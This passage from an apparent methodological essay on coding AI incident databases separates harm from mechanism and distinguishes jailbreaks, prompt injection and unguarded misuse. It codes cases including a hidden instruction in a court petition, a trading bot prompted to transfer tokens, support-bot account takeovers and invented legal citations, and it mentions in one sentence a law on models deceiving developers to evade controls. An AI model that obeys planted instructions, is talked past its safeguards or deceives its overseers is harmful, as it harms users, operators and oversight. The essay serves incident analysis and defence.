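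Their proposed reporting template applies the same distinction. It has a field for what the system did, with the instruction "Avoid causal explanations". It has separate boxes for types of harm and for suspected contributing factors, including an "Unknown" option for the factors. Li and colleagues also coded harms and failure modes separately, so they could count which failures occurred with which harms. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) separately maps the causes, responsible entities and consequences of incidents involving privacy and ethics.

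However, the MIT domain taxonomy is only partly a taxonomy of harm. "Misinformation" and "Discrimination & toxicity" describe harms, but "Malicious actors & misuse" describes who was behind the event, and "AI system safety, failures & limitations" describes what went wrong. The last two domains account for 544 of the 988 classified incidents (55%) on the database's page for the MIT scheme. For those incidents, the domain often gives little information about the harm. For example, the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, with 193 incidents, covers financial fraud, plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery, which cause very different harms. Anyone who uses the MIT domains as an outcome field will also need a separate code for the harm.

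RealHarm mixes the two kinds of category on a smaller scale, since Violence and Toxicity describes an output and Operational Disruption describes an attack. If a user manipulates a shop's chatbot into making hateful remarks, both tags apply, but the entry doesn't record that the attack caused the remarks. Operational Disruption accounts for about 10% of the incidents, but Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 15% to intentional abuse when they count causes separately. The tag therefore probably misses some of the abuse, and its share can't be used to estimate how often users attacked these systems.

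### The case for recording only the outcome

Some databases may reasonably code only outcomes. News reports usually don't reveal the cause, and Paeth and colleagues argue that even mandatory reporting would not always do so. They also point out that many incidents involve no technical failure, as when someone makes a deepfake with software that works as intended. Goals, Methods, and Failures is of little use for those incidents, but a harm taxonomy can still describe them.

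Regulators often need to know about the harm before its cause is established. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which also determine the reporting deadline. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise the rules, a company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days in other cases. Few investigations would establish the cause of a chatbot's answer that quickly, so the European Commission's reporting template requires only a likely cause at first and the definitive one in the final report. Victims have a similar interest in the harm being recorded, and the man in hospital should appear in the statistics even if nobody finds out why the chatbot gave him that advice.

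Outcome codes are less certain than they look. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm only if a clear chain of events connects it to the system's behaviour and it would not have occurred without that behaviour. The insurer's customer might have stopped taking his tablets anyway. A coder can read the advice in a screenshot, but the claim that it put him in hospital is an inference, and the outcome field should mark it as alleged until there is better evidence. Psychological harm is even harder to establish because, as Hoffmann and Frase point out, an observer can watch a violent video and see a child cry at it but cannot observe the harm itself. According to Paeth and colleagues, people applying the Georgetown taxonomy still disagreed on codes even after its makers had repeatedly refined the definitions and examples.

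The law also sometimes requires developers to report incidents in which nobody was hurt. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires them to report certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A record that contained only the injury would be empty for such an event.

On balance, the arguments for outcome-only codes are good reasons to make the outcome compulsory and the mechanism optional. They are weaker reasons to remove the mechanism field, because recording a mechanism as "unknown" does little damage, and a lawsuit or an investigation may reveal the mechanism later.

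### When to leave the mechanism blank

A coder should fill in the mechanism only if something in the record other than the harmful output makes one explanation more likely than the others. If that evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, the coder should mark the mechanism as "potential". If the evidence fits several explanations equally well, the coder should leave the mechanism blank and can list the candidates in a note.

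Coders will probably leave the mechanism blank most often because a report prints the chatbot's answer and nothing before it. Even an answer that praises Hitler doesn't show that a chatbot has no filter, since Tay had filters. Vague explanations from the company are not enough either. "A technical error" could refer to almost anything, whereas Lee's statement about Tay at least identified users as the source of the trouble. If it is doubtful whether the chatbot wrote the text, for instance because the only evidence is an anonymous screenshot, the coder should mark the outcome as alleged and not speculate about the mechanism.

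However, the coder should not leave the mechanism field blank if the record clearly shows unguarded misuse, because the coder then knows how the harm came about even though nothing malfunctioned.

Entering "unknown" is better than leaving the cell empty, because an empty cell would look as if nobody had tried to code the incident.

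## Telling jailbreaks, prompt injection and unguarded misuse apart

When someone deliberately gets a chatbot to do harm, the coder has to choose between jailbreak, prompt injection and unguarded misuse, which can look identical in a news story. For example, the coder can't tell from a phishing site whether its maker got around a chatbot's refusals or simply asked for the page.

The three problems also need different repairs. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the main security risks in language-model applications. The first entry on its 2025 list, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, includes safeguards in the system instructions and input handling among its measures against prompt injection. Preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training. Neither repair helps much against unguarded misuse until someone decides that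 the system should refuse the request.

### Three questions

A coder can tell these mechanisms apart by asking who wrote the instruction the system followed, whether a safeguard covered that kind of request and, if so, whether the user got around it or it never triggered.

| Who wrote the instruction? | Did a safeguard cover the request? | What happened to the safeguard? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
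| Someone whose text the system was processing | Yes, no or unknown | Not needed for the code | Prompt injection |
| The user | No | Nothing to get around | Unguarded misuse |
| The user | Yes | The user's deliberate wording got around it | Jailbreak |
| The user | Yes | It never triggered, although the request was plain | Failure of safety guardrails |
| The user | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, with the candidates in a note |

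Failure of safety guardrails, a mode from the list by Li and colleagues, fits a plain request that gets past an existing safeguard, because the safeguard failed without anyone attacking it. If the safeguard had worked earlier in the same conversation and the user did not deliberately try to weaken it, the code is safeguard erosion. The questions apply only if somebody wanted the bad result, so they don't apply to a patient who asks an honest question and gets dangerous advice, which is not misuse.

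The person who delivers an instruction may not be the person who wrote it. If a secretary pastes a supplier's email into a chatbot, she also delivers any instruction the supplier hid there, but the incident is still coded as prompt injection. This is partly why the procedure starts with who wrote the instruction. The programming site Real Python points out that jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, since planted text can contain jailbreak wording, so a coder who looked at the wording first might record the secretary as the attacker.

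If the system can take actions, its safeguards include limits on them, such as a cap on payments or an identity check. A terms-of-service clause forbidding fraud isn't a safeguard in this sense, because it doesn't stop the system from doing anything.

The best public evidence of a safeguard is a refusal. If a transcript shows that the model declined a request and then complied when the user reworded it, the case for a jailbreak is strong. An elaborate message without an earlier refusal is weaker evidence, because it suggests the user expected a safeguard but there may have been none. A company's claim that someone "bypassed" its safeguards needs the same caution as Microsoft's statement about Tay.

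### Whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complains in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) that people keep using the first term for the second. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications built on language models that work by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. Jailbreaking is a class of attacks that try to subvert the safety filters built into the models themselves. Willison adds that an attack is not prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are joined. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text.

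OWASP takes the opposite view. Its 2025 entry calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's inputs make the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Prompt injection itself covers any prompt that alters the model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways", even if people can't see or read the prompt. OWASP distinguishes direct injection, which comes from the user, from indirect injection, which comes from outside sources such as websites and files. Either can be unintentional, so under this definition a prompt injection doesn't need an attacker.

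*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updates the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a summary by Cisco, the network equipment company, attackers who want to misuse a model can use direct prompting attacks to bypass its defences. The summary lists direct prompt injection, data extraction and indirect prompt injection among the techniques. A coder who follows this scheme would need one field for the attacker's goal and another for the technique, and would fill in both for most jailbreaks.

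NIST's treatment of jailbreaking has probably been part of the dispute too. In a blog entry titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison objected that a report, apparently an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Anyone who codes with NIST's terms should therefore copy the definitions from one edition into the codebook and name the edition.

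There is a good technical argument for OWASP's broad category, since no hard barrier separates the system instructions from the other text that reaches the model. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells testing tools, reports that OWASP's 2026 entry contrasts language models with databases, where parameterised queries keep commands apart from data. Language models have no clean equivalent. Jailbreaks and planted instructions both exploit this weakness, so a security team may reasonably study them together.

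Incident records have a different purpose, and narrower categories suit them better. A record that merges jailbreaks with indirect injections doesn't show whether the user was the attacker or possibly the victim. Coders can also add the narrow codes together later to get OWASP's total, but to split a broad code they would have to reread every report.

Willison's boundary is not quite the one that the three questions draw. When a customer's deliberate wording overrides a shop's system instructions, the questions lead to jailbreak because the user wrote the instruction and system instructions are a safeguard. For Willison it is prompt injection, since the customer's untrusted text was joined to the shop's trusted prompt. The effect on a dataset can be large, as an invented set of 100 records shows:

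| Invented records | Three questions | OWASP, 2025 | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in which a user's deliberate wording defeats the model's refusal training | Jailbreak | Prompt injection (jailbreaking) | Jailbreaking |
| 25 in which a customer's deliberate wording overrides a shop's system instructions | Jailbreak | Prompt injection (direct) | Prompt injection |
| 15 in which an assistant obeys text planted in a document | Prompt injection | Prompt injection (indirect) | Prompt injection |
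| 20 in which a user accidentally sets off unintended behaviour | Neither | Prompt injection (direct, unintentional) | Neither |
| **Total coded as prompt injection** | **15** | **100** | **40** |

A study of these records could report 15, 40 or 100 prompt injections, depending on its definition, without any coding errors. Accidental cases are a particular problem with chatbots. OWASP's wording is broad enough to include a persona breakdown set off by an innocent question, but an engineer searching the database for attacks would not want that case in the results.

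OWASP's definitions also change between editions. OWASP (2023) described prompt injection as manipulation through "crafty inputs", which suggests an attacker. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, considers that description relatively narrow and closely linked to jailbreaks, and says the 2025 version is broader. Respan notes that the identifier LLM06 also changed meaning, from excessive agency in the 2025 list to unbounded consumption in the 2026 list, so a record that gives the identifier without the year is ambiguous.

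### A small count for the top-ranked risk

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list, published in August, is a useful test of how often prompt injection turns up in incident data, because OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. According to Respan, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a community vote for the rest.

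Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten, as it had in 2025, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but coding practice may also contribute. The victim of an injection usually notices the consequence, such as leaked data or an unauthorised payment, but may never find the text that caused it. A coder who knows only the consequence is likely to file the incident under another heading. The low count is therefore weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

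### Coding six incidents

Four of the six cases come from Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, where all four are in the group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Their titles are weaker evidence of the mechanism than they seem.

The labour-court petition (Incident 1497) is prompt injection under OWASP's definition, Willison's definition and the three questions, because the hidden instruction was in material for Galileu, the targeted AI system, to process. The incident's title doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded. If Galileu ignored the instruction, the system worked, and the record describes an attempted attack, not a failure. An attempt can still be recorded as a near harm, but the coder should add "attempted" to the code.

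In Incident 1556, an X user reportedly prompted a Grok-linked trading bot to transfer tokens. The prompt's odd form suggests an effort to get past a restriction, so the case looks like a jailbreak, though the incident's title doesn't establish that the bot had any rule against such a transfer. If the bot would have sent tokens to anyone who asked, the code is unguarded misuse.

Because the two systems were linked, the coder also has to decide which one the record is about before answering any of the questions. The trading bot is probably the better choice, since it moved the money. If the user addressed the bot directly, the user supplied the instruction. If the bot acted on Grok's answer to the user, it was following text that it was processing, which would make this a prompt injection of the bot.

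In Incident 1510, Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts. The attackers probably gave the bot its instructions themselves, though the incident's title doesn't confirm it. A request to recover an account is harmless when it comes from the owner, so the model could not have recognised the harm from the wording alone. The relevant safeguard would be an identity check. If there was no check, this is unguarded misuse. If the attackers persuaded the bot to skip the check, it is a jailbreak. If the check existed but did not run, it is a guardrail failure.

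OWASP would probably also identify excessive agency here, its term for a system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Excessive agency explains how much damage the bot could do, but not why it accepted the request. It could therefore go in a separate field for contributing factors, where engineers could use it even if the mechanism stayed unknown. The same applies to the trading bot.

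In Incident 1534, Google alleged that a group called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini to create phishing sites for text-message scams. If the allegation is true, this was malicious use and the users wrote the instructions, but they didn't necessarily jailbreak Gemini. A request for a web page can look ordinary if the user doesn't reveal its purpose, so a safeguard against phishing might exist but never trigger. As Gemini's operator, Google is better placed than any journalist to find out what the users typed. Until it publishes that evidence, the coder should record malicious use and leave the narrower mechanism unknown.

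In December 2023, a user got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar. He published the exchange as a joke, and the dealership did not sell him the car. His wording was deliberate, and the chatbot was supposed to serve the dealer, so a jailbreak is the most likely code. It remains "potential" because the published exchange doesn't include the dealer's system instructions. If those instructions did not restrict offers or prices, there was no relevant safeguard to get around, and the formal code would be "unguarded misuse", though that term is too strong for a prank whose main harm was embarrassment. Under Willison's definition, the exchange would be a prompt injection if the user's text overrode the dealer's prompt.

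In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD in Britain got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service. The customer had urged the chatbot to misbehave, which suggests a jailbreak, but DPD's explanation suggests that the update disabled or weakened a safeguard. Both may be true, since the update could have made the chatbot comply with prompts it would have refused before. Testing the earlier version with the same messages would help show whether the update made a difference, but outsiders can't do this.

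| Incident | Code on the present evidence | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-court petition (1497) | Prompt injection, attempted | Galileu's output after it processed the petition |
| Trading bot (1556) | Unknown; jailbreak, prompt injection or unguarded misuse | The bot's rules on transfers and the route by which the instruction reached it |
| Meta's support bot (1510) | Unknown; unguarded misuse, jailbreak or guardrail failure | The conversations and the design of the identity check |
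| Phishing sites (1534) | Malicious use (alleged); narrower mechanism unknown | The users' requests and any refusals |
| Chevrolet dealer | Jailbreak (potential) | The dealer's system instructions |
| DPD chatbot | Jailbreak or guardrail failure | The configuration before and after the update |

Only the petition can be assigned a definite mechanism. In the other cases, coders usually don't know whether a safeguard existed, although the company that ran the system does. If coders were forced to choose, they would probably record too many jailbreaks, because a story about someone outwitting a chatbot reads like a jailbreak even if the chatbot had no safeguard to bypass.

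### Whether compliance is a technical failure

Suppose a man asks an image generator for a fake nude picture of his neighbour and it produces one. The developer never trained it to refuse and never added a filter. The man is plainly responsible for what he did, but it is less clear whether the software failed.

On one reading, the generator did not fail, because a failure requires a function that went wrong. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that Li and colleagues describe, for example, engineers list a system's functions and then the mechanisms by which each can go wrong. This generator's functions included producing the images people ask for, but not refusing such requests. On this reading, the developer made a policy decision, and anyone who dislikes the result should argue for a different policy or a law. The absence of a restriction may even be deliberate and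 defensible. A company that tests its staff with fake phishing emails, for instance, has a legitimate use for a model that will write them.

On the other reading, the missing safeguard is itself the defect. A gas heater without a cut-off valve is badly designed even if every part of it works, and developers of image generators can hardly claim that requests for fake nudes were unforeseeable. Li and colleagues' own definition of a "sociotechnical failure mode" is broad enough for this view: a way in which a system, its creators or users, or the social structures around it bring risk or harm to someone. The developer's omission and the man's request can both be failures in that sense. However, the definition doesn't make the omission a *technical* failure, and it gives coders no test for which safeguards a developer should have built.

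The more practical test is what the developer or operator had said the system would do. If it had promised, in published rules or system documentation, that the generator would refuse sexual images of real people, then producing them was a failure, even if nobody had built the safeguard. If it had promised nothing, "never restricted" is the more accurate description, and whether the system should have been restricted is a question for regulators and courts. Because a company that promises nothing can never fail this test, coders should keep "unguarded misuse" as the mechanism in both cases and record separately whether the company had promised a restriction, with the document as evidence. Readers can then apply either view of failure without recoding the incident.

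Counting missing safeguards as technical failures could change a study's main finding. Every incident that began with a plain request to an unrestricted system would then be a technical failure as well as misuse. Li and colleagues' count of malicious use doesn't show how many such incidents it includes.

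## Coding false statements as hallucination

A chatbot can state something false without anyone attacking or misusing it. Coders usually record such a statement as a hallucination, but published definitions differ, and the broadest cover almost any mistake a chatbot can express in words.

### Competing definitions

Li and colleagues code an incident as hallucination when a system makes "false, misleading, or inaccurate claims as if they were facts". A coder needs only the chatbot's answer and a reliable reference to apply the code. Li and colleagues list hallucination as a failure mode, but their definition describes only the output and not how the false claim arose, so it also fits a claim that the system copied from a bad website.

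NIST prefers "confabulation", a psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with invented details without meaning to deceive. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the term to false content that a system presents confidently, and to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same conversation. A coder can therefore spot some confabulations without knowing the facts. For example, if a chatbot says a bridge opened in 1931 and later says it opened in 1934, at least one answer is wrong.

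Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT neither lies nor hallucinates when it produces falsehoods, because it cannot be concerned with truth and its makers designed it to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact. They call the result bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*), so a correct answer from ChatGPT would qualify as well as an invented one. A reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that ChatGPT isn't one.

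Whoever is right, "bullshit" can't serve as a code, because it would fit every answer and so couldn't distinguish one incident from another. The argument is still useful to coders because, if the same process produces true and false answers, an investigator shouldn't expect to find a separate malfunction behind each false one.

For incident records, the narrow definition from the pharmacy case works best, because it leaves out false claims that the system took from a source it was given. The definitions treat the same outputs quite differently:

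| Output | Li and colleagues | NIST | Hicks and colleagues | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented court case | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| A false claim copied from a retrieved web page | Included | Included | Included | Left out |
| A true statement that misleads the reader | Included | Doubtful | Included | Left out |
| An accurate summary that ignores the user's instructions | Left out | Included | Included | Left out |
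| A correct citation | Left out | Left out | Included | Left out |

### How a model invents a court case

The best-known invented court decision is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT produced for two New York lawyers. They needed legal authority to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing it.

When asked for case law, the model is much more likely to begin a case name than anything else, because legal writing in its training data answers such questions with citations. Many surnames are possible, and the model picks one. After the surname, "v." is almost certain, and an airline's name is likely to follow because the question was about airlines.

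After the case name *Varghese*, the model produced the citation "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which gives the volume, the series of law reports, the page, the court and the year. For a famous decision, the training data repeats the same numbers after the same name, so the right numbers are also the most probable. A case that never happened has no right numbers, but the model has still learned what a volume number looks like. It spreads the probability over many plausible numbers, and the program picks one the same way it would pick a correct one.

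A language model builds later text on earlier text, so the facts, reasoning and quotations in an invented case tend to fit its name and court, sometimes for pages. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers who had cited them submitted purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written these too, and they contained more invented citations. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer "I know of no such case", but nothing in the process looks the case up. Theorists have mathematically linked the rate of such errors to errors in classification.

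Fluency hides the error because readers normally take a precise citation as a sign of work. A person who gives a volume and page number has usually had the decision open in front of them, but a model can produce the same format without a decision because every citation follows the same template. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who collects these cases, makes this point in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He adds that no lawyer knows all past cases, so "the only way to know it actually exists is to check it". Checking the citation for *Varghese* would have taken a minute and shown that the page belongs to a different decision, *J.D. v. Azar*.

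### From user complaints to court filings

Incident 464 in the AI Incident Database concerns references invented by ChatGPT. It is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The entry on the database's *ChatGPT users* page describes "non-existent but convincing-looking citations and links" and calls them "hallucination". The code is well supported, because ChatGPT could not search the web at the time and so could not have copied the links from a retrieved page. However, the record covers an unknown number of users, yet it counts as one incident, the same as a single faulty brief filed by one lawyer.

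In Incident 507, ChatGPT falsely told users that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had in fact helped expose the bribery, which involved a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. The error was probably not random, because articles about the scandal mention his name close to words like "bribery" and "prison", and a model that has learned those associations can easily put him in the wrong role. No professional carelessly relied on the output, so hallucination is the only code needed.

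Hood's name appears again in Incident 855. In November 2024, ChatGPT reportedly produced errors when a prompt contained any of several names, including his, because of hard-coded filters intended to prevent defamatory output. If OpenAI added the filter for Hood in response to his complaint, the fix for the first incident led to the second. Incident 855 should still have its own code, failure of safety guardrails, because a safety feature caused it.

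The lawyers who cited *Varghese* represented a passenger in *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, codes the case as "Fabricated Case Law" (10), "False Quotes" (1) and "Misrepresented Case Law" (7). Its summary mentions at least six nonexistent decisions, so the number in a tag probably shouldn't be read as a count of invented cases.

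Later filings involve larger firms and a wider range of errors. At least nine of the 19 formal-record failures in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 concern court proceedings. They include "phantom legal quotations" from Claude Console in a case about layoffs by the Trump administration (Incident 1499) and a Boies Schiller brief that allegedly cited a nonexistent case (Incident 1555). In Incident 1573, an Indian company-law tribunal itself reportedly relied on hallucinated precedents.

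Incident 1558 concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in April 2026. According to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, the firm admitted three dozen errors. Some were reportedly fake passages attributed to real cases, but the firm described others as clerical. A coder can therefore record hallucination for the motion but can't count all three dozen errors as hallucinations. The firm's letter to the judge would be a better source than this second-hand account.

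### The database of court cases

Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025 because he found little data on how common the problem was. His database had 149 cases that June and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

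The number of cases per quarter may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to her article. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but some of it may disappear as he finds more cases from the latest quarters. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, about 250 more than the total of Robert's figures, so he was probably still adding older decisions.

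Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with an exception for some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The total is a poor measure of how many false citations lawyers file. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons to expect an undercount: many hallucinations go unnoticed, courts don't mention many of those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

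His categories are more precise than the single code most schemes use, and "hallucination" is too broad a label for some of them. The approximate counts below come from Blaze News and date from when the database held about 1,800 cases. A case can fall into several categories.

| Charlotin's category | Approximate cases | Meaning | Best mechanism code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case law | 1,500 | The decision doesn't exist | Hallucination, if an AI system wrote the citation |
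| Misrepresented case law | 750 | The decision exists but doesn't support the claim | Unclear without the conversation; a lawyer can also misread a case |
| False quotes | 500 | The quoted words aren't in the decision | Hallucination, unless the system had the decision's text |
| Outdated advice | 30 or more | The law was once as stated | Outdated knowledge |

### Whether the unchecked filing needs a second code

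Li and colleagues found that nearly all incidents combining hallucination with harm to human rights or civil liberties involved someone presenting AI-generated falsehoods in court. They also coded these incidents as improper use, as they did Crabill's motion (Incident 615). In their view, "both failure modes were necessary" for the harm.

*Mata* seems to support this. The judge would not have received a brief citing invented cases if ChatGPT had supplied real decisions, or if the lawyers had looked up the decisions before filing.

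Other conditions pass the same test. The lawyers said that their research subscription gave them poor access to federal decisions, and with a better one they might not have used ChatGPT. Li and colleagues mention a Canadian lawyer who said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate. If that is true, a clearer warning might also have prevented the harm, and lack of transparency would be a third necessary failure. So a coder can't use necessity to decide where to stop adding failures. Li and colleagues' instruction to code the most proximate issue doesn't help either. Read strictly, it would leave only improper use, because the lawyer's omission came last.

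The answer also depends on which harm the coder means. Both failures had to happen for the court and the other side to waste time on the fake cases in *Mata*, but they don't fully explain the penalty. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he punished them partly for standing by the cases after others had questioned them. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, quotes the court as saying that it would probably have imposed "lesser sanctions" if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The size of a fine is therefore a poor measure of how serious the hallucination was.

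In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, some of the harm might have occurred without hallucination. Without the fake passages, the motion would still have contained the clerical errors, though the firm might not have had to apologise for those.

Joint coding is still right for most of these filings, for the more modest reason that the model and the lawyer failed in different ways, the record often contains evidence of both failures, and each has its own remedy. The lawyer's failure can be plain. A Louisiana lawyer's law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, and the judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

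Coders should not automatically add improper use to a hallucination code. Li and colleagues coded 33 more incidents as hallucination than as improper use, so at least 33 hallucination incidents don't have the improper use code. A nonexistent case in a filing is good evidence that the lawyer didn't look it up. If evidence proves that the lawyer knew the case was fake, malicious use is the better second code.

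People who represent themselves are harder to code than lawyers, and they account for more of the US entries. Vaquill AI downloaded the database in October 2026 and found 885 US entries for self-represented litigants and 587 that involved a lawyer. Li and colleagues limit improper use to tasks that require "professional license/training" or fall under industry standards. Because that limit concerns the task, the improper-use code arguably covers a tenant who drafts her own brief. But she needs no licence to do so, and she may have no legal database for checking citations. A coding scheme should settle this in advance, most simply by applying the code to anyone who filed unchecked citations and recording in a separate field whether that person was a lawyer.

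Judges can also fail to check false citations. Charlotin's entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a May 2026 California appeal, lists both a lawyer and a judge as the party using AI, and the appeal court reversed the judgment. When a false citation passes from a brief into a ruling, the record should name both the lawyer and the judge, because both failed to check it.

### The evidence that justifies the code

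To code a hallucination as known, a coder has to establish that the statement is false, that an AI system produced it, and that it didn't come from the user or from a document the system was given. Errors traceable to a retrieved document belong under source-grounding failure.

In legal cases, the easiest thing to prove is that a citation is false, since anyone can search for the decision and courts often report having done so. It is much harder to prove that an AI system wrote the citation. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal court found in May 2023 that a self-represented man had cited fictitious authorities. The court wrote only that he might have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. Charlotin lists the tool as "Implied".

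Such entries are common. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill AI counted 321 with the tool "Implied" and 145 with the tool "Unidentified". Only 117 name a product. An invented decision with a complete citation and a plausible holding looks like a model's work, but people also misquote cases and mistype page numbers, so a single wrong quotation is weaker evidence than six nonexistent cases. Without an admission, a transcript or a named tool, the coder should enter "hallucination (potential)".

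A coder can't tell where an error came from by the tool's name alone. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that some legal research products hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve real documents before answering. A coder would need the retrieved passages to tell whether the product misstated one of them or added something that none of them contained.

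### False statements that need another code

The definition by Li and colleagues would cover all of the following errors, but each has a different cause and usually a different remedy.

If a chatbot takes the correct wage and the correct number of weeks but multiplies them wrongly, it has made a reasoning error, and giving it a calculator may prevent the next one. The closest mode in Li and colleagues' list is failure of commonsense reasoning. If the chatbot multiplied correctly but made up the wage, the code is hallucination. Coders can often tell the two apart when the answer includes the working.

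Outdated knowledge can also cause false statements. A model may cite a statute that parliament repealed after the training data was collected. The statement was once true, and newer data or a search would correct it. An error belongs in this category if the claim was correct at some earlier date, so Charlotin's category for outdated advice shouldn't count towards a total of hallucinations in the narrow sense.

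A chatbot may also agree with a user's mistake. Suppose a user writes that the Supreme Court abolished a tax in 2019, and the chatbot confirms it. The false claim came from the user, so the mechanism is more likely sycophancy than hallucination. If the chatbot also invents a case name and a quotation from the judgment, those details are hallucinations, and the record should have both codes. Coders need the user's messages to make this distinction.

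Many records' titles don't give enough detail to choose among these codes. In Incident 1635, ChatGPT reportedly gave a couple the wrong hours for a ropeway on Mount Misen in Japan, and they were stranded after a hike. The hours may have come from an old timetable or from a current web page that the system misread, or ChatGPT may have invented them. Incident 1279, in which several chatbots allegedly gave incorrect guidance on British savings accounts, could involve an allowance that had changed, a miscalculation or an invented rule. Unless the underlying reports include the chatbots' answers and any links they gave, the mechanism for both incidents should be coded "unknown", with the possible mechanisms listed in a note.

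## Telling source-grounding failures from hallucination

A chatbot that looks things up can give a wrong answer without inventing anything. It may copy a false claim from a web page or misreport an accurate one. In either case, a coder who can obtain the source can often find out what went wrong.

### How a system answers from documents

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages and stores them in an index. For each passage it usually also stores a long list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the program converts it into numbers the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest, often with the help of a keyword search. It then copies the best few into the model's context window. Either the model writes the links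 in the answer as part of the text, or the program attaches them afterwards.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. A joke about glue on pizza can match a question about pizza better than any serious recipe. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington explains in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong*, "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right." The model may also write from what it learned in training instead of from the passages.

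In an invented case, a student asks her university's chatbot how many days' notice she must give to postpone an exam. The correct answer is 10, but the chatbot answers 14. The error could have arisen at any of five points.

| Point of failure | What happened | What a comparison with the source shows | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant found | The exam rules aren't in the index, so the model supplies a typical deadline | There is no source, or only sources on other subjects | Add the rules, or make the chatbot admit that it found nothing |
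| Bad or outdated source found | An old handbook, still in the index, gives 14 days | Answer and source agree, and both are wrong | Remove the old handbook |
| Good source misread | The current handbook gives 10 days for exams and 14 for essays | The source contradicts the answer but has the wrong figure in another context | Split the passages better or use a more capable model |
| Citation doesn't support the claim | The answer links to a page about exam fees | The source doesn't mention deadlines | Check each claim against its link before showing the answer |
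| Source ignored | The model had the 10-day rule in its context window but wrote the deadline common at other universities | The source contradicts the answer, and the figure 14 appears nowhere in it | Train or instruct the model to prefer the passage |

The system may also find both handbooks and blend them, a risk that MIT Technology Review mentions.

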